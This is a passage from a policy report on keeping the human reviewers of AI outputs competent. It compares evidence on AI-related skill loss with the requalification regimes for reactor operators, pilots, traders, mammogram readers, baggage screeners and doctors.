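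Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills, which seems to conflict with Casner and colleagues' results. This may be partly because Casner's team counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally, so they could have missed smaller losses of precision in pilots' flying.

These studies compared different pilots instead of following the same pilots for years. Pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it, so the link between recent practice and skill doesn't prove that practice preserved their skill. It does suggest that seniority is a poor guide to current ability. Aviation regulators already require recent practice. An agency that wants to know which referees could manage without the AI tool should probably ask how many appeals each has recently decided without it, rather than how long each has worked there.

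### Never learning the skill

A reviewer may also be unable to find errors because she never learned how. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this problem with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

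The programmers with AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find mistakes in AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how programmers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, where programmers asked for explanations or otherwise worked to understand the code, average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who worked to understand the code may have been better learners anyway.

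Other experiments suggest that AI can help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who used it for explanations gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round.

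None of these experiments shows that experienced workers forget what they know. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, like the Patriot crews, had never learned the skill in the first place, so their result supports testing people without AI before they start reviewing, but not retesting them later. An initial test would be especially useful in an agency like Nevada's, where new staff may learn the work from AI drafts.

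The two problems may be connected, though. In a 2020 review of safety-critical professions, which Gan and Gan cite, Vlasblom and colleagues found that how well people retain a skill depends partly on their initial training, as well as on practice and the complexity of the task. A referee who learned from AI drafts might therefore start with less skill and lose it sooner.

### How often to retest

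Research on skill retention is much older than current AI. The armed forces have long needed it, because soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose unused skills faster when a task is cognitive or depends on accuracy than when it is physical. NASA slides on the pilot research list recalling procedures and reasoning through steps among the skills that need regular practice.

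Studies from the 1970s found that pilots who stopped flying kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly after a few months. Most AI reviewers do procedural work. A referee deciding appeals, for example, has to remember the law, apply it step by step and notice small mistakes. If referees lose skill the same way, those who never decide an appeal without AI might need a test more than once a year.

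How often reviewers should be tested depends heavily on how fast they lose skill. In Gan and Gan's model, a team that starts at 75 percent unaided detection and stops practising falls below 50 percent by the fifth period. If a period were a month, the team would spend more than seven months below 50 percent before an annual test. If the team lost 5 percent of its skill a month instead of the model's 15 percent, it would stay above 50 percent for about 14 months, so an annual test would be frequent enough.

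No study described here measures how quickly people who review AI outputs lose skill. An agency could estimate this by testing different groups of reviewers after three, six and twelve months with the tool. It would need to compare group averages, because individual scores are too imprecise. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 sound ones has a typical error of about 0.8 on their scale of skill, while the reviewers in their middle example would lose only about 0.37 in one period without practice. The agency could start with a short interval and lengthen it if the scores held up.

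The interval between tests could also vary by skill. An agency might test referees' legal reasoning every few months but check only once a year that they can operate the software, particularly if they use it every day.

### When losing a skill may be acceptable

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a decline in unaided skill isn't necessarily bad. They make this case in a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, they write, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other things. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image for polyps might get a more complete view of the bowel and make better decisions about treatment. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots.

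This argument is strongest when the person and the tool together do better than the person used to do alone. In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had the tool, so the results don't show an improvement. They may not show that the tool reduced detection either, because the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment and the patients may have differed. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI and showed no clear loss of skill afterwards, which is much better evidence for van de Sande and colleagues' view.

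They also accept that the loss becomes unsafe if an organisation doesn't preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it.

The harm from losing a skill depends largely on which skill a reviewer loses. Nevada's referees could probably forget how to search a legal database by hand without much harm, as long as they could still tell whether a statute applied. But if the law relies on them to find the tool's mistakes, they must still be able to recognise those mistakes. If an agency believes the tool is now so reliable that this ability no longer matters, it has a reason to measure the tool's error rate and then consider dropping the review, but not to keep reviewers who can't do it.

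### A study that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. Gan and Gan propose a longer study in which an organisation gives its teams an AI checker in random order, some much later than others. Every team takes an unaided test before the rollout and again at intervals. The tests use new cases with known answers, so changes in the patients or appeals each team receives cannot distort the scores. The researchers also record how much unaided work and training each person does.

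Comparing teams that have the checker with teams still waiting for it would show whether introducing it makes reviewers worse at detecting problems unaided. The researchers would then test whether lack of practice is the cause by randomly assigning some teams extra training to replace the practice they had lost. They would need many cases or many teams, since the loss of skill over a few months could be smaller than the measurement error in a single test.

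The researchers could also plant errors in ordinary work to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. If reviewers kept doing well on announced tests but missed more planted errors after their team received the checker, they would still have the skill, and the organisation would need to change how they work. If their scores on the announced tests fell too, and extra practice prevented the fall, lawmakers would have good grounds to require both practice and retesting. If neither measure declined over several years, one initial test would probably be enough for that kind of work, at least until the system changed.

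## Requalification of reactor operators, airline pilots and algorithmic traders

Regulators in nuclear power and aviation required retesting without waiting for a trial like this. Reactor operators and airline pilots supervise automated equipment that rarely fails, and they must keep practising and passing tests for as long as they do the job. Financial regulators also set rules for people who build or oversee trading algorithms, but those rules are much less strict. All three regimes offer models for a rule on AI reviewers, although there is less evidence that they improve performance than their long history might suggest.

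### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work the controls of American reactors and the senior operators who direct them. Applicants take a written exam on the plant's technology and the regulations, and an operating exam on a control-room simulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates for senior licences at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who took these exams in 2011 after nearly two years of preparation.

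The NRC's *Initial Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* (1999) lets plant owners prepare and grade the written exam and prepare the operating test, which the NRC then uses to judge applicants. The NRC checks the owners' tests against its national criteria, the *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, so the questions can fit a particular plant while the standard stays roughly the same across the country. This partly answers the objection that no single exam could suit every workplace, although reactors have much more in common than benefits offices and recruitment firms do.

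A licence covers only one plant. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, according to the August 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before they resume, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

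Ordinary shifts keep reactor operators familiar with the plant but give them little practice with emergencies. The rules therefore list 27 manoeuvres and failures for operators to practise, where these apply to the plant's design. They must practise 12 of them every year, including starting up the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. They must practise the other 15 every two years, including responding to faulty nuclear instruments and the malfunction of an automatic control system. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant.

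Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam as part of a requalification programme of at most two years. If they fail, the NRC may require more training, and evidence that they completed it, before they return to licensed duties. The plant owner must offer a faster requalification course to anyone whose evaluations clearly show a need for it. Owners keep each operator's exam answers until the licence is renewed, so an inspector can see what an operator got wrong and what training followed.

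The licence expires after six years, and the NRC renews it only if the operator has passed these exams and tests. This is step 5 of the ladder, maintained competence.

### Why the NRC stopped examining every operator

In 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set rules for simulator training, operating tests and the agency's role in requalification exams. From May 1987, every operator had to pass an NRC written exam and operating test at some point during the six-year licence, in addition to the plant owner's tests.

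The NRC dropped this requirement seven years later. Its *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) explains that NRC examiners were largely repeating work the plant owners already did. In a pilot in late 1991, NRC examiners and the owners' evaluators independently assessed the same crews and reached the same results.

The NRC had also found that when operators performed badly, the root cause was generally a weakness in their plant's training programme. Two thirds of the programmes it judged unsatisfactory had significant problems with emergency procedures. Some had not given operators difficult simulator exercises, and others had not retrained them after the procedures changed. The NRC thought it would find these problems sooner by inspecting the programmes than by examining operators when their licences came up for renewal.

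The NRC also expected inspection to save it about $1.45 million a year, roughly half of what it would have spent on the exams, and to save plant owners another $1.24 million.

Of the 42 comments on the proposal, 36 supported this change and six opposed it. The state of Vermont argued that the NRC had discovered the poor programme at the Vermont Yankee plant only because it examined operators itself. Illinois doubted that owners would keep up the quality of their training without periodic independent tests. It proposed regular inspections of crew exams and an independent test every six years, taken by all operators at the same time.

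The NRC replied that inspections would also have exposed the problems at Vermont Yankee, since inspectors would grade some of the same tests as the owner's evaluators and compare the results. It planned to inspect programmes at least every two years, though it might skip the site visit at plants that performed well. It also kept the power to examine operators itself, for example if operator error played a major part in an incident or if an inspection showed that a programme wasn't working.

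One supporter of the change pointed out that plants had been rearranging their crews so that people whose six years were nearly up could take the NRC's test together. These crews could pass even though their members did not normally work together. An agency that tested AI reviewers in pairs might create the same problem if it let managers choose the pairs.

### What the reactor results show

During the years of federal exams, the pass rate rose from 81 to 90 percent for training programmes and from 83 to 91 percent for individuals. Ten of the first 79 programme evaluations were unsatisfactory, compared with six of the next 120.

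These figures suggest that the exams encouraged plants to train their operators better, or at least to prepare them better for the exams. The figures don't show which of these happened. The NRC also changed its exam procedures in 1988 to match the plants' own training more closely, which could have raised the pass rates by itself. An operator's exam result also doesn't measure how safely the plant runs.

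The evidence supports outside checks more strongly than it supports any particular interval between tests. Independent exams can find weak programmes, as when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified specific faults in programmes that plant owners were running at the time, which the owners could then correct.

We can't tell from the 1994 decision whether inspection worked better than examination. The NRC predicted an improvement, but every plant moved to the new system under the same rule. A trial in which some plants kept the federal exams would have been more informative.

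The operator-licensing rules may soon change again, because the NRC is revising Part 55, which contains them (*The Future of Operator Licensing*, NRC, 2026). Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the proposal announced in September would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

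### Airline pilots

American airline pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which requires a written test, a flight test and normally at least 1,500 hours of flying. They also need a rating for the type of airliner they fly.

To keep flying passengers in a type of aircraft, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. A pilot who has not can requalify by making three takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, in a simulator or an aircraft under a check pilot's supervision.

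Under the standard federal rules, captains must pass a proficiency check every 12 months. Between these checks, they take either another check or a simulator training course. The intervals are longer for first officers. Many large airlines use an alternative programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with its own cycle of training and evaluation.

Under the standard rules, a pilot who fails a manoeuvre may receive some training during the check and try again. If the pilot still fails, the airline can't use them until they pass. This is stricter than the rule for reactor operators, which says only that the NRC "may" require more training before an operator returns.

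The minimum of three takeoffs and landings leaves out much of what a pilot may need to do when automation fails. A pilot could switch the autopilot on soon after each takeoff, switch it off shortly before each landing, and still satisfy the rule. Pilots seem to lose the mental skills of manual flying sooner than the physical ones, but the rule may mainly protect the physical ones.

In 2013 the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training, as Gan and Gan recount. A working group of government and industry experts made a similar recommendation later that year.

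Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined how the FAA was following this up. According to Gan and Gan, the Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flying. The agency also had little ability to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were getting the extra practice it had recommended.

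The FAA has since repeated and expanded its advice, including in a 2022 circular on managing an aircraft's flight path. Since March 2019, it has also required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly slowly by hand, fly departures and arrivals by hand, and keep control without reliable airspeed readings. The crew of the Air France jet faced that last situation in 2009.

It is hard to measure how much any of these rules improve safety because they apply to the whole industry, so researchers can't easily compare tested pilots with similar pilots who were never tested. Aircraft, air traffic control and crew procedures have also changed over the same decades. The studies that link recent practice to better manual flying support requiring practice, but they don't show that three landings in 90 days is the right amount. Proficiency checks have more direct value, since they stop some pilots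 from flying until they can perform a required manoeuvre.

### Trading algorithms

A trading algorithm can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a fault, so financial regulators also set requirements for the people responsible for it. Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, has required some of these people to pass the Series 57 exam and register as securities traders. The rule covers those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and some related securities, and those who supervise that work day to day.

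The FINRA exam covers trading and its rules, such as those on reporting trades. Candidates do not have to find a fault in their own firm's algorithm. FINRA wanted the people who design these systems to know securities law, which could prevent an algorithm from breaking a rule its designer did not know about. A programmer could still pass the exam and miss a serious error in the code.

Under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that uses algorithmic trading must employ enough staff who understand its systems, its trading strategies, how to monitor and test them, and its legal obligations. The firm must define the necessary skills itself, keep them up to date through continuous training, and evaluate them regularly.

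In Britain, firms must certify at least once a year that certain staff are fit and proper for their jobs, taking account of their competence, training and qualifications. These include staff who approve the use of a trading algorithm or a change to it, and those who monitor whether it complies with the firm's obligations. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification regime from statute and letting regulators replace it with more flexible rules.

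| | FINRA | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Pass an exam | Have or acquire the skills the firm defines | Receive a certificate from the firm |
| Minimum practice | None | None | None |
| Repeat check | Annual course | Regular evaluation by the firm | Annual certification by the firm |
| Consequence of failing | Registration becomes inactive | Left to the firm | The person can't do the job without a certificate |
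| Route back | Complete the course, or normally retake the exam after two years of inactivity | Left to the firm | Satisfy the firm and receive a new certificate |

When someone starts, FINRA's regime is at step 4 of the ladder for knowledge of the rules, but its annual requirement is a course, which is closer to step 3. A British firm could test its staff every year, which would put it at step 5, or it could renew their certificates based on a manager's appraisal.

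The EU's rule for traders is stricter than Article 26(2) of its AI Act, which does not expressly require deployers to define the necessary skills or reassess them. Legislators who think a uniform exam for AI reviewers would be unworkable could copy the rule for traders. They would still need to add some outside check, because a firm that defines the necessary skills loosely can easily conclude that its staff have them.

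No good evidence shows that any of these regimes improves performance. FINRA's rule began to apply to all its member firms on the same date, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the market. The European and British regimes are even harder to assess because each firm chooses its own evaluation. A high pass rate may mean that a firm's staff are excellent or that its evaluation is easy.

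A costly mistake at Citigroup's London trading business also shows the limits of checking people's skill. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up alert without scrolling through all the warnings in it. The mistake presumably didn't come from a lack of knowledge, so an absolute limit on the size of an order would have been a more reliable remedy than another exam.

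### What would carry over to AI review

Reactors and airliners change more slowly than AI tools. A reactor operator may work with much the same control room for years, so last year's test remains relevant. But a single update could change the mistakes that Nevada's appeals tool makes, so a fixed annual test might come too late.

The nuclear rules cover smaller changes by requiring training programmes to keep operators informed of new designs and procedures. Training can fall behind such changes, as it did in the programmes that failed to retrain operators on revised emergency procedures. A rule for AI reviewers could similarly require a new test at regular intervals and after any update that substantially changes the errors the tool makes.

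Simulators may be less of an obstacle. A nuclear simulator is expensive because it has to reproduce the controls and behaviour of a particular plant. Nevada could simulate a referee's work far more cheaply with old hearing records, the usual software and a set of wrong drafts. Skilled staff would need some time to prepare the correct answers, especially for cases where two good referees might disagree.

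Choosing which errors to test is the harder part. Nuclear engineers can list 27 manoeuvres and failures because they understand how a reactor works and have decades of experience with it. A new AI tool has no comparable list, and its errors may look just like its correct outputs. An operator who loses electrical power in a simulator usually knows that something has failed and has to respond well, whereas a referee with a wrong draft first has to notice that it is wrong. In this respect the referee's job is closer to those of mammogram readers and baggage screeners, whose tests measure whether they find a target.

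Minimum practice would also need a different definition. The nuclear rule counts hours in the role, but a Nevada referee could spend 60 hours a quarter approving AI drafts without deciding one appeal herself. A practice rule for referees should count the appeals they decide before seeing the AI's draft. The agency's software could record these automatically, which would avoid the problem the Inspector General found at the FAA.

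The number of reviewers is a bigger obstacle. In 1992 the NRC used the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff to examine reactor operators, a small profession. More than 200,000 EU companies use AI. Only a minority will have high-risk systems, but governments still could not realistically examine every reviewer themselves.

Even the NRC's later approach would require many inspectors at that scale. Its programme inspections usually took two inspectors a week on site. Visiting 10,000 deployers every two years would mean 5,000 visits a year, which would require about 220 inspectors who each spent 45 weeks a year on site. Visiting a random 5 percent of deployers each year would require about 22. A mixed system therefore seems more practical, in which employers test their reviewers and the regulator inspects a sample of the tests and repeats some of them.

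By the time the NRC handed testing back to plant owners, its examiners had spent years learning what a good programme looked like, and the pilot scheme had shown that the owners' evaluators agreed with them. Plant owners also have a strong interest in avoiding an accident that could destroy their reactor. A benefits agency loses much less when a reviewer misses an error, so it has less reason to set a demanding test. An AI regulator that left testing to employers from the start would also have little to compare their tests with. Regulators would probably do better to run some exams themselves for the first few years, as the NRC did, and delegate once they knew which employers they could trust.

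The administrative burden matters more when the possible harm is smaller. The NRC estimates that the paperwork for its operator rules takes 171,299 hours a year across 94 respondents, or about 1,800 hours each. That is close to one full-time employee per respondent, not counting time spent on training and tests. A nuclear plant can handle this workload, but it would be unreasonable for a small company that uses AI to screen a few hundred job applicants.

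The nuclear rules do adjust some requirements to the type of reactor. Operators of research and test reactors need only four hours at the controls each quarter to stay active, and six supervised hours instead of 40 to return. The NRC also now weights mistakes on its operating test by their importance for safety. A rule for AI reviewers could likewise require less practice where mistakes are minor and reversible, and treat a reviewer who overlooks a wrongful denial of benefits more seriously than one who overlooks a mistaken date that changes nothing.

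## Retesting of mammogram readers, baggage screeners and doctors

Mammogram readers and baggage screeners do work very similar to AI review. They search long runs of normal images for the rare abnormal one, and they may not learn of a miss for years, if ever. Doctors' work in general is less similar, but researchers have been able to compare doctors who must recertify with older colleagues who are exempt. They can't easily make that comparison with pilots or reactor operators.

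### Counting mammograms

The United States mainly regulates how many mammograms a doctor reads. Under federal rules in the eCFR, a doctor normally needs 240 supervised readings within six months to qualify, and then at least 960 readings every 24 months. Doctors must also earn 15 continuing education credits every 36 months, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). A doctor who falls below 960 readings must complete supervised readings before working alone again, either 240 or enough to bring the total back to 960, whichever is less.

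Clinics must compare their mammogram readers' findings with later biopsy results, but the rules don't set a minimum detection rate for readers. When the government proposed the rules in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that no continuing competency test for mammogram reading existed.

The American minimum works out to 480 mammograms a year. If 5 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, a reader at that minimum will read mammograms from two or three women with cancer a year. If she misses one, her record won't show whether she was careless or unlucky. The European standard is 5,000 mammograms a year, which would include about 25 cancers.

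*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) tested whether readers who read more mammograms read them better. It used three years of records from England's breast screening programme, covering 759 readers and 6.1 million women's mammograms.

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
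| 2,000 | 58 | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 53 | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.7 | 17.0% |

The busiest readers found almost exactly as many cancers as the least busy but recalled 13 fewer women per 1,000, so reading volume predicted false alarms but not detection. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011) found much the same in an American study of 120 radiologists, *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*.

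These studies compare different readers, so they don't prove that extra reading reduces false alarms. Clinics may give more work to readers who are already good. Neither study gives regulators much support for raising the minimum to catch more cancers.

### Testing mammogram readers

British readers also have to take a test called PERFORMS, which Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. Twice a year, every reader in the UK screening programme receives 60 cases with known answers, including many difficult cancers. A reader might take a year or more to see that many hard cases at work. Readers' test results are compared with their real screening results every year under the programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*.

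The test does separate groups we would expect to differ. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reported that 59 new readers detected 72 percent of the cancers in one set, while 726 experienced readers averaged 86 percent, so the new readers missed about twice the share of cancers.

It is harder to show that the test predicts how well an individual reads at work. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) reports that a regional study found a strong correlation between test results and real cancer detection. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) sorted 447 readers from across the country into four groups, according to whether they detected many or few cancers at work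 and recalled many or few women. Readers who detected many cancers scored significantly higher on the test than those who detected few and recalled many women.

But the differences were small. The study's statistics imply that a reader's group accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in test scores. This probably understates the connection between test scores and real detection rates, because sorting readers into four groups discards information and the detection rates are imprecise. A reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year would find about 115 cancers in three years, and chance alone would typically move that figure by about a tenth. Even so, an employer that ranked its readers by one PERFORMS score would often get the order wrong.

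A smaller study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, compared 41 readers' test results with the change in their real detection rates around the year they first took such a test. Readers who found more of the test's cancers improved more at work (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect), while those who correctly cleared more of the normal cases improved less (−0.53). One explanation is that some readers improved their detection partly by calling more images suspicious, which would also mean more false alarms. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that taking the test caused any of the improvement.

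The content of a test may also change what readers do. In October 2021, because false alarms were rising, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases that look suspicious but don't need further investigation. Among the 317 readers who took this set and the ordinary tests before and after it, the recall rate fell significantly. The readers were volunteers and the cases differed between rounds, so this evidence is only suggestive.

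### What AI changes for mammogram readers

AI has so far changed mammogram readers' work more than it has changed the rules about their competence. In the United States, a mammogram counts toward a reader's required minimum even if software has already marked the suspicious areas. A reader could therefore meet the minimum for years while rarely searching an image unaided.

Volume standards may also become harder to meet. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and the EDITH trial, announced in 2025, was designed to test whether one reader with AI could replace them. Suppose ten readers share 25,000 women's mammograms a year. Moving from two readings per woman to one would cut each reader's average from 5,000 readings to 2,500. A programme that required 5,000 would have to cut its readers to five, lower its standard, or count practice cases towards the total. If AI also cleared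 the obviously normal images, a higher proportion of the rest would show cancer, and reading 2,500 of them might be better practice than reading 5,000 was before.

This is easier to handle with a test set than with a count, and a test set can also be used to test software. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Chen and colleagues gave PERFORMS cases to a commercial AI system and compared it with 552 human readers. On average, the humans detected 90 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 76 percent of the cases without cancer. With its threshold set to match theirs, the AI scored 91 and 77 percent. A screening programme needs this comparison to decide whether a human check still helps. But a test taken without AI would not identify readers who do well alone but follow false AI findings, as the inexperienced radiologists did.

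### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the software records the error and alerts the screener. This gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. It also makes threats seem more common, which matters because people who rarely see a target become more likely to judge an image clear.

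In the United States, this is one part of a demanding regime run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which GAO, Congress's audit office, describes in *Aviation Security* (2016). New screeners must complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training, and pass certification tests. Every year they take a proficiency review that covers X-ray images, bag searches and pat-downs. Those who fail a part get remedial training and another try, but can lose their jobs if they fail it two or three times. Screeners also need remedial training if they find too few of the inserted images in a month or fail a covert test. On paper, this regime is step 5 of the ladder.

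European rules are similar. Screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88 percent of the inserted images.

That rate may overstate screeners' skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and about a third looked unrealistic in some way. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. If screeners found every unrealistic image because it looked odd, they would have found about 82 percent of the realistic ones. Only 8 percent of the images looked unrealistic when the software put the threat in a bag instead of among loose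 items in a tray.

### How tested screeners missed 67 of 70 items

In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The number came from officials briefed on the results, which remain classified. In *TSA* (2015), Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, testified that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. They got consistent results at all eight airports they tested. The failures therefore can't be excused on the grounds that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, as the TSA's head had earlier described the agency's own covert testers.

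The covert tests examined body scanners, which look for objects under passengers' clothing (Bumgardner, 2019, *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*). Much of the screeners' own testing had instead used inserted threat images, which test whether a screener can read an X-ray of a bag. A screener could score 100 percent on those images and still fail at the body scanner.

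The annual review did include a pat-down, but screeners performed it in an unused lane or a classroom, knowing that an examiner was watching. In one covert test, an investigator set off a metal detector, and the screener who then searched him, who had presumably passed the pat-down test, missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Screeners at a real checkpoint also had a queue to clear. After taking over the agency, Neffenger (2016) acknowledged in *TSA's 2017 Budget* that managers had put speed ahead of security, so staff were under pressure to clear passengers without resolving alarms properly. He also found that screeners didn't fully understand what their equipment could and couldn't do, and that some procedures for resolving alarms were inadequate even when followed.

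The scores were also unreliable. The share of screeners who passed the annual review on their first attempt dipped in 2010, which officials attributed to stricter examiners after the TSA stopped using a contractor. The share rose in 2015, after the agency split the review into quarterly parts and allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt at practical tasks. Neither change is good evidence that screeners had become better or worse at finding bombs.

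The TSA's local covert tests, about 6,500 a year, were supposed to provide a more realistic check. Airport staff ran them and often struggled to find people whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers.

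Some of the testing wasn't happening. TSA had switched off threat images on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. In 2013 nearly 14 percent of airports sent headquarters no threat-image results, and TSA had no process for detecting this. GAO later found that training compliance had also dropped by 15 to 26 percentage points at five airports in 2018 without TSA officials knowing.

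The 67 failures show that an organisation can run every kind of test and still not know how well its staff protect the public. Testing screeners may still be useful, since nobody knows how untested screeners would have done.

### After the retraining

Between July and October 2015 the TSA retrained its entire screening workforce of more than 42,000 people. Two years later the inspector general's office tested checkpoints at 20 airports. The results were again classified, but *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that a source, asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, replied, "You are in the ballpark." If both unofficial figures are roughly right, the failure rate fell from about 96 to about 80 percent, which is still very poor. The tests probably differed, so we can't credit the whole fall to retraining.

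Bumgardner told Congress in 2019 that covert tests kept finding complacent staff, vague procedures and limited technology. By then, the TSA had completed only one of the eight recommendations from the 2017 tests.

The latest known round, whose findings the inspector general issued in November 2025, also found serious vulnerabilities. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA leadership that could act on it, and that the TSA had not formally responded after nearly five months. Investigators had asked whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough for passengers to keep their shoes on, a question that retesting screeners would not settle.

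### Doctors who had to recertify and doctors who didn't

Private boards certify American medical specialists. A certificate isn't a licence, but many hospitals and insurers require one. Until 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine issued certificates for life. Doctors it certified from that year on had to renew every ten years, partly by passing a knowledge exam, but those with older certificates were exempt.

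Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues used this cut-off in *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care-Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (2014). They compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The two groups were almost the same age and had trained under similar conditions, so the comparison is unusually fair. After the requirement took effect, hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by similar amounts among both groups' patients. Health care costs rose by $167 less per patient per year among patients of the doctors who had to recertify.

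Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison of 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals. They found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control. The sample was small, and recertification had less room to help because the hospitals already monitored these measures closely.

A later study by Gray and colleagues (2018) was more favourable. Internists who had kept up their certification gave diabetic patients the recommended blood-sugar tests more often than those who had let it lapse, by about 4 percentage points. But these doctors chose whether to recertify, and conscientious doctors may be more likely both to renew and to order routine tests. Several researchers on both of Gray's studies worked for the board that runs the exam.

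Doctors' exam scores seem to predict patient outcomes better than whether the doctors were required to take the exam. In 2021 Gray and colleagues examined 48,632 visits by patients with symptoms that doctors often misdiagnose. Patients whose doctor scored in the top third on the exam's diagnostic questions had 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 over the next 90 days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom third. Other differences between the doctors may explain part of this difference in deaths.

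The two findings are compatible because a test can distinguish stronger doctors from weaker ones without improving anyone's skills. If most doctors eventually pass and return to the same work, the requirement will have little effect on their patients, however accurate the scores are. To improve care, a board would have to use the results to retrain doctors or restrict what they do.

Many doctors object to the cost of recertification. Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015) estimated that the internal-medicine programme would cost each doctor an average of $23,607 over ten years, mostly the value of their time. Doctors also complained that the exam covered conditions they never treated and didn't let them look things up, as they can at work. In 2015 the board apologised, saying "We got it wrong", and suspended requirements to assess doctors' practice. Critics set up a rival board that relies on continuing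 education instead of an exam.

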